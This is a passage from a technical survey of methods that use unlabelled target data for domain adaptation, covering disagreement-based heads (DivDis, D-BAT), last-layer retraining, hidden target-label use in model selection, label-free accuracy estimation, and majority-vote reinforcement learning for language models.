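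Disagreement between heads is also a better way to choose which inputs to label here than a single model's uncertainty. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that choosing inputs by uncertainty fails when a model has learned a spurious correlation, because the model can be highly confident on inputs it gets wrong.

### D-BAT: models that disagree in sequence

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method called D-BAT at about the same time. It trains separate networks one after another. The first learns from the source labels in the ordinary way. The second learns the same labels, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs. With two classes, the penalty on an input is

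$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_m(y)$ is the probability that network $m$ gives class $y$. Suppose the first network gives a cow on sand a 90% probability of being a camel. The penalty is 1.71 if the second network does the same and 0.20 if it says 10%.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case where two binary features predict the source label equally well. If the first network uses one feature and the unlabelled data contain the feature combinations missing from the source data, the second network learns the other feature.

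They tested D-BAT with unlabelled inputs from the test distribution and with unlabelled inputs from elsewhere. The table gives the test accuracy of the better of the two networks:

| Task | Source only | D-BAT, target inputs | D-BAT, other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digits joined to vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Standard Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |
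| Tumour slides | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

For the vehicle task, the other inputs joined digits to pictures of things such as frogs and cats instead of cars or trucks. Disagreement on these inputs helped the network learn about cars, but only about a third as much as disagreement on inputs with cars and trucks. On the tumour slides, unlabelled images from another hospital gave two-thirds of the gain that images from the test hospital gave.

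The better network was chosen by validation accuracy. On the two tasks with joined images, source labels couldn't have distinguished the networks, so the choice presumably relied on labelled images in which the link was broken. These results therefore depend on some labels too.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues ask whether an ordinary source-trained network has already learned the right feature but gives it too little weight. They replace its head with a linear probe trained on a small labelled set with equal numbers from each group. For Waterbirds this set has about 500 images, fewer than the network's 2,048 features, so they add a penalty that sets many of the probe's weights to zero.

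Retraining the head raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on a mixture like the training set, where the background is a useful clue. When the featuriser was trained without any exceptions, retraining the head raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%.

Another test supports the same conclusion. A network trained only on images with matching backgrounds reached 94% worst-group accuracy when the birds appeared on plain grey, almost the same as a network trained on balanced data. So it had learned to recognise the birds, and its errors on ordinary images came from the weight its head gave to the background.

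However, it may not have learned this from the source data, because the featuriser had been pre-trained on ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues skipped the source training and fitted a head directly to the ImageNet features, using the same balanced set, they got 88.7%, so source training added only about four points. It added much more on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and blond men make up only 1% of the training set. There, the same comparison gave 73.1% without source training and 88.3% with it.

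### Exposing rules and choosing between them

These experiments suggest that unlabelled inputs can be used to find the candidate rules, and labels to choose between them. This fits the two-worlds argument and the poor results of methods that have only unlabelled inputs. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested such methods on three benchmarks with spurious correlations and very few unlabelled target examples. Most generalised poorly, and some did worse than source-only training. One explanation the paper gives is that alignment can match the backgrounds instead of the objects.

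But the inputs expose the right rule only under certain conditions. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) reran DivDis and D-BAT from the published code to examine these conditions in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They scored each method by the best rule it found, so their results are an upper limit on what someone could achieve by using labels to choose among the rules, however many labels they had.

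The unlabelled data must include examples that break the link between animal and background, such as cows on sand. If they show only cows on grass and camels on sand, every head that fits the source labels makes the same predictions on them, so the methods have no disagreement to use. Benoit and colleagues expect both methods to fall to chance in this case. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about methods that look for a rule that holds across several labelled environments. If the environments don't differ in how the spurious feature behaves, even unlimited data may not identify the right rule. A few diverse environments can therefore be more informative than many similar ones.

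A different problem arises when every unlabelled image breaks the link between animal and background, showing only cows on sand and camels on grass. The animal head and the background head then always give opposite predictions, so each head's prediction determines the other's. Their mutual information is 0.69, the same as for two identical heads, so DivDis penalises the pair it is meant to find. D-BAT favours this pair, but it works less well when half the images keep the link, because it also trains the second network to disagree on images that the first classifies correctly.

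The experiments on MNIST-CIFAR are consistent with this. Benoit and colleagues found that D-BAT did best when no unlabelled image matched the source pattern, and DivDis did best when half of them did. A method could lose up to 30 points of accuracy at other proportions, and neither tuning the penalty nor adding heads made up for the loss. A developer would struggle to choose the right method in advance, since measuring the proportion directly requires target labels.

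### Disagreement that produces useless rules

Even with suitable unlabelled data, heads can disagree without any of them being useful. Suppose the target data consist of one image of a cow on sand and one of a camel on grass. There are three ways to label them wrongly: both as cows, both as camels, or with the two labels swapped. Heads that produce these labellings can all fit the source labels, and any two of them disagree on at least one image. But none gets more than one image right, so no set of labels could be used to pick out a good head. Benoit and colleagues prove that, with $n$ target images, there can be $2n-1$ such heads, with every pair disagreeing on at least half the images and none labelling more than half correctly.

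The second network can also easily disagree with the first without learning anything new. If the target images come from a different camera, it can use the background as before on source images and reverse its answers on target images. It then fits the source labels and disagrees with the first network on every target image. When half the target images have matching backgrounds, both networks are right on half of them. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises when telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning another feature.

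In practice, whether these methods find a useful rule depends on which rules the network tends to learn. Benoit and colleagues showed this by training D-BAT on one labelled set with each of two specially built unlabelled sets. A simple fully connected network scored 89.2% with the first unlabelled set and 55.4% with the second, while a ResNet-18, a standard image network, scored 56.7% and 77.0%. The two architectures learn different rules first, and D-BAT works best when the unlabelled data contradict the rule that its first network has learned.

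The choice of pre-trained network also mattered a lot on Waterbirds-CC. With the second-best network tested, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4%, and using up to five heads made no real difference. The best network scored at most about 20 points higher, so the replication probably fell well short of the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported, possibly because the training settings differed.

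*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that several losses used to encourage disagreement don't guarantee the greatest possible disagreement when minimised, even with unlimited data. It proposes a replacement loss that might also benefit methods like D-BAT.

Other recent work uses disagreement between heads to detect outliers, which doesn't require any head to be right. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains heads to develop different biases on unlabelled data and treats inputs on which they disagree as likely outliers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) takes a similar approach with satellite and aerial images, encouraging the heads to disagree on blurred copies of the training images. Developers can use these methods to identify predictions they should distrust, but not to correct them.

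### Features that the network never learned

Last-layer retraining, like any linear probe, depends on the features the network has already learned. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds from random weights, retraining the head raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. The network had fewer than 5,000 training images, too few to learn what a waterbird looks like. On CelebA, which is much larger, the same procedure reached 85.0% without pre-training.

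The other clear failure was MNIST-CIFAR with complete correlation, where the digit is much easier to learn than the vehicle. To find out what the network had learned about vehicles, Kirichenko and colleagues trained another network on the digits alone, then retrained its last layer on the joined images. It reached 61.4%, about the same as the network that had seen vehicles throughout training.

The digit-only network also did about as well on the version with clothing, reaching 92.1%. This weakens the case that the original network had learned to recognise clothing, because features learned from digits were evidently good enough. A high score after retraining shows that the features contain the necessary information, but not that they contain it because of source training.

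Unlabelled inputs may have an advantage here. DivDis and D-BAT train the featuriser as well as the heads, and both scored above 70% on MNIST-CIFAR with complete correlation. Those scores are average accuracies from different networks, so they aren't directly comparable with the worst-group results of last-layer retraining. If a fair comparison confirmed the advantage, it would mean unlabelled inputs can make a network learn a feature it would otherwise have ignored, not only expose rules it could already represent.

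Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on images made of four small pictures, each of which predicted the source label perfectly. With four heads, the best accuracy on the hardest picture was 53.4%, barely better than guessing, although a model trained for that picture alone could reach 68.7%.

### From pasted birds to natural shifts

In constructed datasets, either of two known cues predicts every source label, and the target data cleanly break the link between them. Natural shifts are usually less tidy. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Changing the weights in the head can therefore remove the background's influence while leaving the bird's intact. The cues in an ordinary photograph may not separate so easily.

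Tests on ImageNet suggest that retraining only a network's last layer is often not enough to change which features it relies on. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by texture instead of shape. On images where the two conflict, an ordinary network went by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

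The closest natural counterpart to Waterbirds is a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in place, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. DivDis raised the AUC for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737, a small improvement. Lee and colleagues had arranged for half the unlabelled X-rays to show a drain, which a hospital could do only if it already knew that drains were the problem.

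Results also vary when the cues are real attributes of a photograph. Lee and colleagues built four tasks from CelebA in which the label and the misleading cue were completely correlated. DivDis beat source-only training on three of them. On the fourth, where the label was wavy hair and the misleading cue was high cheekbones, DivDis scored 67.1% and source-only training 71.9%. On Office-Home, where no misleading cue had been deliberately introduced, D-BAT gained only 0.7 points.

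Tumour detection is the exception, where D-BAT gained almost 13 points. DivDis reached 90.4% on the same task, using unlabelled slides from a hospital other than the test hospital. Lee and colleagues compare this with five input-only methods from WILDS 2.0, the best of which scored 86.7%, but they leave out SwAV, which did slightly better than DivDis. They attribute DivDis's success to ambiguity in the source slides. That is plausible, since a detector could rely on tissue structure or stain details, but the accuracy figures alone don't establish it. Comparing what the two heads respond to, as they did for the digits and vehicles, would be a more direct test.

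## Re-evaluation studies: target labels hidden in tuning and selection

DivDis openly uses a handful of target labels to choose between its heads. Researchers developing methods they describe as input-only often make the same kind of choice with thousands of target labels. Training doesn't use those labels, but the researchers still have to set the alignment weight, learning rate and stopping point, and decide which variant of the method to publish. They usually try many options and keep whichever scores best on labelled target data.

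### The best of twenty runs

Suppose a source-only model classifies 70% of a target hospital's slides correctly. Its developers train an adaptation method 20 times with different settings. Target accuracy across the runs follows a bell curve with a mean of 68% and a standard deviation of 4 points, so a typical run is worse than no adaptation. The best of 20 runs lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or 7.5 points. Developers who use the target labels to pick the best run will therefore report about 75.5%, a gain of 5.5 points over the source-only model.

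Without target labels, they need another score to rank the runs, such as accuracy on held-out source slides. If that score also follows a bell curve and has a correlation of $\rho$ with target accuracy, the top-ranked run has an expected target accuracy of

$$68+1.87\times4\times\rho.$$

With $\rho=0.2$ this is 69.5%, which is below the baseline. Adapting the model is better than leaving it unchanged only if the correlation exceeds 0.27.

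Trying more settings makes the published number look better, even though the algorithm is the same. With 100 runs, the best should reach about 78%. The run chosen with $\rho=0.2$ would only match the baseline.

### Published methods under equal tuning

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) examined 49 papers from leading conferences, 35 of which had official code. For 30 of these, the code selected models by their accuracy on the full set of target labels, and for three more it used target labels in some other way. Only 11 of the 35 papers mentioned their selection method. Six papers claimed to use an established label-free rule, but the code for five of them used target labels.

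They then re-implemented algorithms from 20 papers and tried 100 random settings of each one per task. They still chose the settings by target accuracy, so this part of the study isolates the effect of equal tuning. On Office-Home, the source-only model averaged 62.6%, DANN 65.7%, and the best algorithm, MCC, 69.8%. MCC penalises predictions that confuse one class with another. Seven of the 22 algorithms scored below the source-only model, even though their settings were chosen using target labels.

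The differences between methods also shrank. In papers from 2021, the best method beat DANN by an average of 20.3 points on the Office-Home task where the gap was widest. In the re-run, the widest gap was 7.9 points. Some of this could be because the re-run used the same optimiser and batch size for every algorithm, which may not have suited all of them.

The study also illustrates how choosing a variant can leak target labels. DANN's domain classifier can take as input either the network's internal features, as in the ordinary version, or its final predictions. Using predictions was 1.5 points better on Office-Home, but in adapting from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds it scored 69.1%, compared with 93.8% for the ordinary version. A team that tried both on its benchmark and published the better one would have used target labels to choose, even if it never tuned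 anything afterwards.

Next, Musgrave and colleagues used label-free rules to choose among all the algorithms and settings on 11 tasks. One rule favours models whose predictions are individually confident and varied overall. Models chosen by this rule averaged 68.2%, compared with 82.6% for models chosen using target labels. Source-only models averaged about 71.5% on held-out images from the same targets, so a developer who followed the rule would probably have done slightly worse than one who simply used a source-only model.

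Another rule, soft neighbourhood density (SND), favours models whose target features lie close together. A network that turns every image into the same features satisfies this perfectly, and on all 11 tasks SND selected a model that was no better than guessing. A third rule, deep embedded validation (DEV), weights source errors by how much each input resembles the target. It also selected useless models until the researchers discarded every model whose source accuracy was below 98% of the source-only model's, which raised DEV's average accuracy to 67.5%. But they had derived the 98% cut-off from the models with the best target accuracy, so it depended on target labels.

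### A million checkpoints

The results improve when the developer has already chosen an algorithm and only needs to choose its settings and stopping point. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) compared 35 versions of label-free rules, using a million checkpoints saved from ten algorithms on 31 tasks. With the best rule for each algorithm, accuracy was on average 1.7 to 6.3 points lower than with selection by target labels, depending on the algorithm.

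These are average accuracies over the 12 DomainNet tasks:

| Algorithm | Chosen by target labels | Chosen by a label-free rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| DANN | 57.2% | 50.3% |
| ATDOC | 55.2% | 54.5% |
| BNM | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| MCC | 61.6% | 60.9% |

DANN beats ATDOC, a pseudo-label method, only when settings are chosen using target labels, and loses to it otherwise. The best rule for choosing DANN's settings without them was accuracy on held-out source images, which ranked the unadapted model first on these tasks, so DANN lost its whole gain. Five of the other algorithms also lost theirs. MCC kept 10.6 points of its 11.3-point gain, which is good evidence that some input-only methods can work without hidden labels.

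MCC's rule, ClassAMI, clusters the features and measures how well the clusters match the model's predicted labels. Musgrave and colleagues recommend it for MCC and BNM, but they matched rules to algorithms using target accuracy on Office-31, Office-Home and DomainNet. On the digits task, which they didn't use for the matching, the source-only model scored 57.6%, while the models selected with ClassAMI scored 49.9% for MCC and 24.8% for BNM. They describe the task as an outlier, with a different network and very different data. A developer with a new target can't tell in advance whether it will also be an outlier.

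### Beyond photographs

In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) examined whether these problems extend to other data and simpler methods. They tested 20 methods that don't train a deep network, covering 51 shifts in images, text, tables and brain signals. They split the source and target data into training and test parts, then split the training part again. With the inner split, they chose settings using a label-free score. They then measured final accuracy on the outer test part, whose labels had played no role in that choice.

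They also measured how closely each score tracked target accuracy:

| Selection score | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on target labels | 0.98 |
| Circular validation | 0.71 |
| Importance-weighted source accuracy | 0.56 |
| MixVal | 0.34 |
| Entropy, DEV, SND | 0.06 or less |

Circular validation adapts a model from source to target, uses it to label the target inputs, then adapts back to the source and checks the predictions against the true source labels. MixVal blends target inputs and checks whether the model's predictions on the blends are consistent.

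The correlation of 0.71 probably makes circular validation look better than it is. The calculation pools all the data sets, so a score can correlate well with target accuracy by being high on easy data sets and low on hard ones, even if it can't rank the settings within any of them. When the circular-validation score was close to 1, target accuracy could be anywhere between 50% and 100%.

Simple linear methods performed best. On the eight real data sets, accuracy averaged 65% for source-only training, 69% for CORAL and 71% for LinOT. Both CORAL and LinOT map the source onto the target with a linear transformation. Training on target labels gave 87%. Several more flexible methods lost up to 10 points when tuned with a label-free score instead of target labels. In a smaller test of deep networks, DANN raised accuracy by one or two points on Office-Home and Office-31 but lowered it from 54%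 to 41% on brain signals.

Some target information remains even here, because Lalou and colleagues assigned each method the label-free score that gave it the highest average target accuracy on the real data sets. Choosing one of a few scores for all the data sets leaks much less than tuning on each data set, but the results may still be slightly optimistic.

### Labels from a third distribution

Benchmarks can avoid label-free rules by supplying labelled validation data. In GeSS, the validation data come from the target, so its scores are like the 75.5% in the invented example. DANN therefore had labelled target data for validation when it gained almost seven points on the z′10 decay, the same help it turned out to need on DomainNet.

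In WILDS 2.0, Sagawa and colleagues used labels from a third distribution, rather than the target, to tune their methods and decide when to stop training. This works only if settings that suit one new distribution, such as data from a new hospital, also suit the next.

Evidence from language models suggests caution about that assumption. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested checkpoints on seven other data sets for the same task. For some pairs of these data sets, checkpoints that did unusually well on one, given their accuracy on the original distribution, also tended to do unusually well on the other, while for other pairs the relation was negative. The sign for a given pair could also change with the model. One set of checkpoints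 scored 86.0% on one data set and 49.7%, no better than guessing, on another.

These experiments mean that using a third distribution as a guide to the target needs some justification, for example that the two hospitals use the same scanner. They don't show that tuning in WILDS 2.0 went wrong, because they cover only one task and no methods that train on unlabelled target data.

Musgrave and colleagues argue that anyone with labelled target data should train on it, because some labels are better than none. But in the GeSS results, fine-tuning on 100 labels usually made the model worse. A small labelled set may be more useful for checking whether to adapt the model at all.

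### Estimating accuracy without labels

If developers could estimate target accuracy from unlabelled inputs, they could choose settings honestly and would know when to keep the source model. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simple method called average thresholded confidence (ATC). It finds a confidence threshold $t$ on held-out source data and reuses it on the target:

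$$P_S(\text{confidence}<t)=\text{source error},\qquad \text{estimated target error}=P_T(\text{confidence}<t).$$

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 held-out source slides wrong. If its confidence is below 0.72 on 100 of the 1,000 slides, the developer sets $t=0.72$. These needn't be the 100 slides it got wrong, since only the counts have to match. If 500 of 2,000 target slides fall below 0.72, the estimated target error is 25%. Garg and colleagues report that ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, on shifts that included corrupted photographs and several WILDS data sets.

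ATC fails when the model makes wrong predictions with high confidence. In the balanced toy problem, the source error is 2.3%, and the model's confidence is below about 70% on 2.3% of source patches. At the target hospital, its confidence is below that threshold on 5% of patches, so ATC estimates an error of 5%, while the true error is 42%.

ATC doesn't use the proportions of the predicted labels, which can reveal errors. The source model labels 92% of the target patches as tumour. If half of all the target patches really are tumour, at least 42% of the predictions must be wrong. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, found that confidence-based estimates were worst when predicted and true label proportions differed most. Their method, COT, assumes that the target has the same label proportions as the source. It assigns labels to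 the target inputs in those proportions, matching the model's predictions as closely as possible, and uses the remaining mismatch as the estimated error.

The toy problem shows what that assumption is worth:

| | Balanced | 80% tumour | Balanced, reversed stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC estimate of error | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| COT estimate of error | 41% | 46% | 41% |
| True error | 42% | 17% | 58% |

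COT is almost exactly right when its assumption holds and badly wrong when the proportions change. Neither method can detect the reversed stain.

The developer can also train two networks on the same source data with different random starts, and estimate each network's error as the share of target inputs on which the two disagree. If they disagree on 300 of 2,000 slides, the estimated error is 15%.

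This works under a particular kind of calibration. Suppose that 80% of training runs would label each slide in a group as tumour, and that 80% of the slides in that group do contain tumour. Two runs disagree on such a slide with probability $2\times0.8\times0.2=0.32$. A single run is wrong with probability $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8$, which is also 0.32. But in the toy problem every run puts its boundary near 0, so the runs agree almost everywhere and share a 42% error. Lu and colleagues found that this estimate, too, got worse as predicted and true label proportions moved apart.

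A more cautious approach is to train a second network to disagree with the first, as D-BAT does, while keeping its feature mismatch low. If the second network can disagree a lot, the first network's predictions are doubtful. Musgrave and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it requires training a new network for every checkpoint.

No estimate of this kind can work for every shift, and the flu clinic provides a small demonstration. The figures are the same as before: in July 10% of patients had flu, with fever in 80% of them and 20% of the rest, and in January half of all patients have a fever. One classifier predicts flu for everybody with a fever, while the other never predicts flu. Their January error rates depend on why fevers became more common:

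| Classifier | Label shift: more patients have flu | Covariate shift: a fever means flu as often as in July |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts flu if there is a fever | 20% | 36% |
| Never predicts flu | 50% | 17% |

The July records and the January temperatures are the same in both columns. Any rule that uses only those data must choose the same classifier in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

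Garg and colleagues proved more generally that an accuracy estimate can be right for every classifier only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the source data and target inputs, fully determine $P_T(Y\mid X)$. If a classifier's answer is changed for one kind of input, the change in its accuracy shows which answer is right more often there. Anyone who could estimate every classifier's accuracy could therefore find the best classifier, which unlabelled inputs alone do not allow.

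### Pre-training that already includes the target

Target data can also enter a comparison through pretraining, before anybody chooses a setting. Most of the networks in these studies start from weights pretrained on ImageNet or on text and images from the web. If the pretraining data contained pictures like the target's, the "source-only" baseline has already had input-only access, and if those pictures had captions or class labels, it may have had something close to label access.

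This changes what the recovered share means. Suppose a network that starts from random weights scores 60% when trained with source labels, 75% when unlabelled target images are added, and 80% when those images have their correct labels. The unlabelled images recover 75% of the 20-point gap. Now suppose the network has pre-trained on a web collection full of similar images, and the three scores are 74%, 76% and 80%. The recovered share falls to 33% because the baseline has already learned much of the target images' content, even though the images may be just as informative as before.

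For a developer who will use the same pre-trained network anyway, the smaller gain is the relevant one. But it doesn't show that source labels alone make models robust, or that target images have little value. The tumour experiments in WILDS 2.0 are easier to interpret because their networks started from random weights, so earlier exposure to microscope slides can't explain either the baseline's accuracy or SwAV's gain.

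Exposure during pre-training is hard to check. Boglioni and colleagues ran two tests for whether their language models had seen the test sets, and most of the results were inconclusive, though the models had apparently not memorised the test sets outright. OLMo2's training data are public, but searching them directly was harder than the researchers had expected. A test for memorised examples would also miss the more common problem of pre-training on other data from the same domain.

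### What a fair comparison should report

Most of these problems are cheap to fix, because they concern what researchers write down and which models they include.

1. The paper should list every use of target labels, including those that chose the settings, the stopping point, the variant of the method and the selection rule itself.
2. It should give two scores for each method, one with settings chosen by target labels and one with a label-free rule fixed in advance. The first estimates what the method could achieve, and the second what a developer without labels would get.
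3. Every method, including the source-only baseline, needs a similar number of trial runs and the same selection procedure. The unadapted model should be one of the candidates.
4. If labelled validation data come from the target or a third distribution, the comparison should include a model that trains on them.
5. Final accuracy should come from target examples that played no part in adaptation or selection, with the spread over repeated runs.
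6. The paper should name the pre-training data and say what is known about their overlap with the target. "Source-only" should mean that the network started from random weights or from data known to exclude the target. Otherwise "pre-trained, then source labels" is more accurate.

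## Language models trained on unlabelled or sparsely labelled target tasks

The levels of access also apply to language models, where the input is a question and the label is the correct answer. Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer its pharmacists' questions. If the hospital has ten thousand past questions and nothing else, it has input-only access. If a senior pharmacist has answered fifty of them, it also has label access. Sometimes the label is a rating instead, such as which of two responses is better.

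The hospital may also own drug handbooks. They contain no questions, so they aren't labelled data in the usual sense, but they state many of the answers. A language model can therefore learn much more from unlabelled text than a tumour detector can from an unlabelled slide.

A source-only baseline is harder to define for language models, because they have already trained on a large part of the web. Most studies use the model before adaptation as the baseline.

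### Continued pre-training

The oldest way to use unlabelled text from the target task or its domain is to continue pre-training on it. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, and continued this training on unlabelled text from one of four domains: biomedical papers, computer-science papers, news or reviews. They then fine-tuned it on labelled examples from eight classification tasks in those domains. The extra training on domain text improved results with both large and small labelled sets, and training on the task's own unlabelled inputs as well improved them further.

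These experiments used labels from the target task, so the gains show how much unlabelled text adds to target labels, not how well it replaces them. In WILDS 2.0, masked language modelling did not improve performance on product reviews when all the labels came from the source.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Newer methods train on unlabelled questions with reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics, the program usually compares each answer with a reference answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the reference answer with a vote. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, works as follows:

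1. The model answers the same question 64 times, with some randomness, and a program extracts the final answer from each response.
2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Every response that ends in this answer gets a reward of 1, and every other response gets 0.
4. The training program updates the model on 32 of the responses, making the rewarded ones more likely.
5. On the next pass through the questions, the updated model votes again.

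This is self-training with an unusual learning signal, since the model also learns from the responses that lost the vote.

Whether the vote is right depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and its errors are spread over dozens of different numbers. About 26 of the 64 responses then agree on the right answer, and no wrong answer gets more than a few votes. The reward is therefore the same as it would be with a reference answer.

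On another question, 30% of responses are right, 50% share one wrong answer, and 20% are scattered. With 64 responses, the wrong answer gets about 32 votes and the right one about 19. Training then rewards the common error and penalises the correct responses, so only the scattered 20% get the correct reward. The right answer wins by chance about 3% of the time. With 256 responses, that falls to about one in ten thousand, so sampling more responses makes training more likely to reward the wrong answer.

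He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how the reward changes these shares. If a share $p$ of responses gives the majority answer, and one round of training runs to its optimum, the new share is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near its previous state. With $\beta=1$, the two questions develop like this:

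| Rounds | Scattered errors: right answer | Shared error: right answer | Shared error: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 16% | 73% |
| 2 | 83% | 7% | 88% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% | 95% |

Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that it reaches the same result if the majority answer never changes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof. On this account, label-free training sharpens the model by making the majority answer more probable, whether or not that answer is correct.

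Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong vote can still produce mostly correct rewards. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, the vote was right on 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them didn't match the wrong pseudo-label and correctly received a reward of zero. The 92% figure overstates how good the reward is, however. The model scored about 13% on the exam, so if its training responses were about as accurate, giving every response zero would have been right 87% of the time and taught the model nothing.

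### Comparison with training on true answers

On that exam, TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. The model trained on the test questions themselves, without their answers, but Zuo and colleagues also tested each trained model on benchmarks it had not trained on, and it improved there too.

They also trained the same model on MATH-500 with the true answers, as a fully labelled reference. The two learning curves nearly coincide. The result is remarkable, but it comes from one model on one benchmark, and part of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scored 25.9% on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale and 36.3% on the middle fifth, which is odd if a lack of mathematical skill was holding it back. Its responses to the easiest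 questions averaged 2,339 tokens (word fragments), against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and its accuracy on those questions was 71.2%. The model had probably learned, among other things, to stop and state its answer. Either kind of reward would teach that, which could help explain why the curves are so close.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, made a more informative comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on identical mathematics questions, once with true answers and once with majority votes, then tested both models on MATH-500, which had almost no overlap with the training questions. After 20 updates, the gains over the untrained model were as follows:

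| Measure | Gain from votes | Gain from true answers | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single response | 23.7 points | 26.2 points | 90% |
| Accuracy of the majority of 64 responses | 2.6 points | 9.9 points | 26% |

The second share is imprecise, because the 95% interval for the 2.6-point gain runs from 0.5 to 4.7. Even so, the difference between the rows is large. Before training, the majority answer among 64 responses was already right on 74.7% of questions. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give in one response the answer it could already reach by voting. This saves a lot of computation, but a developer who was already prepared to sample 64 responses would gain little from it and considerably more from training on true answers.

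Zuo and colleagues did find larger improvements in the vote itself. On AMC, another competition, the 1.5B model's single responses after training scored on average more than 20 points higher than its original majority vote. Pure sharpening that treats each question separately can't produce a gain beyond the original vote.

### Collapse

The early gains often don't last. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that training on majority votes closely tracked training on true answers at first, and at its peak roughly doubled the original model's performance. With longer training, performance could collapse. The paper suggests stopping early, at a point chosen with a small labelled validation set. That works, but it requires the developer to have some labels.

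To examine the collapse, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics questions and tested it on three competitions. Early in training, rewards based on majority voting matched or beat rewards based on the true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because it measures agreement, and a model's answers can all agree and still be wrong. The researchers varied four training settings and found that performance eventually deteriorated under nearly all combinations. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the questions.

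They also tested four rewards based on the model's confidence, which failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, which favours short responses, so the model's answers became too brief. Rewards for low average entropy led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and one of the confidence rewards deteriorated most slowly.

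He and colleagues found that training on small sets of questions did not collapse, even when the model's initial answers were all wrong. They recommend label-free training for such small sets. TTRL's published gains come from sets of at most a few hundred questions, so they are evidence about adapting to a small target, but provide little evidence about whether the method would keep working on a large one.

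One experiment used an entropy reward to train the model on 25 questions, one at a time. For 22 of them, the model just became more confident in the answer it already preferred. For the other three, the preferred answer changed between right and wrong.

Another experiment seems to contradict the sharpening account. He and colleagues trained separately on six questions for which the most highly rewarded response was usually wrong, and the model still began to answer two other questions correctly. But those two were among the 25 questions in the earlier experiment, for which the most highly rewarded response had usually been right. The model was already close to answering them correctly, so greater confidence of any kind may have been enough.

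### Wrong votes that cancel

Wilson and colleagues offer a better explanation of why improvement spreads between questions. Each training step adds up the adjustments from hundreds of questions and applies the total to shared parameters. In their measurements, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore has little effect unless the errors from many questions push the parameters in the same direction.

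Suppose every question pushes the model one unit in the same useful direction and adds an error of five units in its own random direction. With 16 questions, the useful pushes add up to 16 units, while the errors partly cancel and amount to about $5\sqrt{16}=20$. With 256 questions, the useful pushes total 256 units and the errors about 80. If all the errors pointed the same way, they would grow as fast as the useful part, and adding questions would not help.

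Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing the expected update under various rewards with the update from true answers. A cosine of 1 means that the two updates point in the same direction, and −1 that they are opposed. These results are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers, some rewards flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
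| True answers, some flipped according to response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True answers, more flipped according to response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

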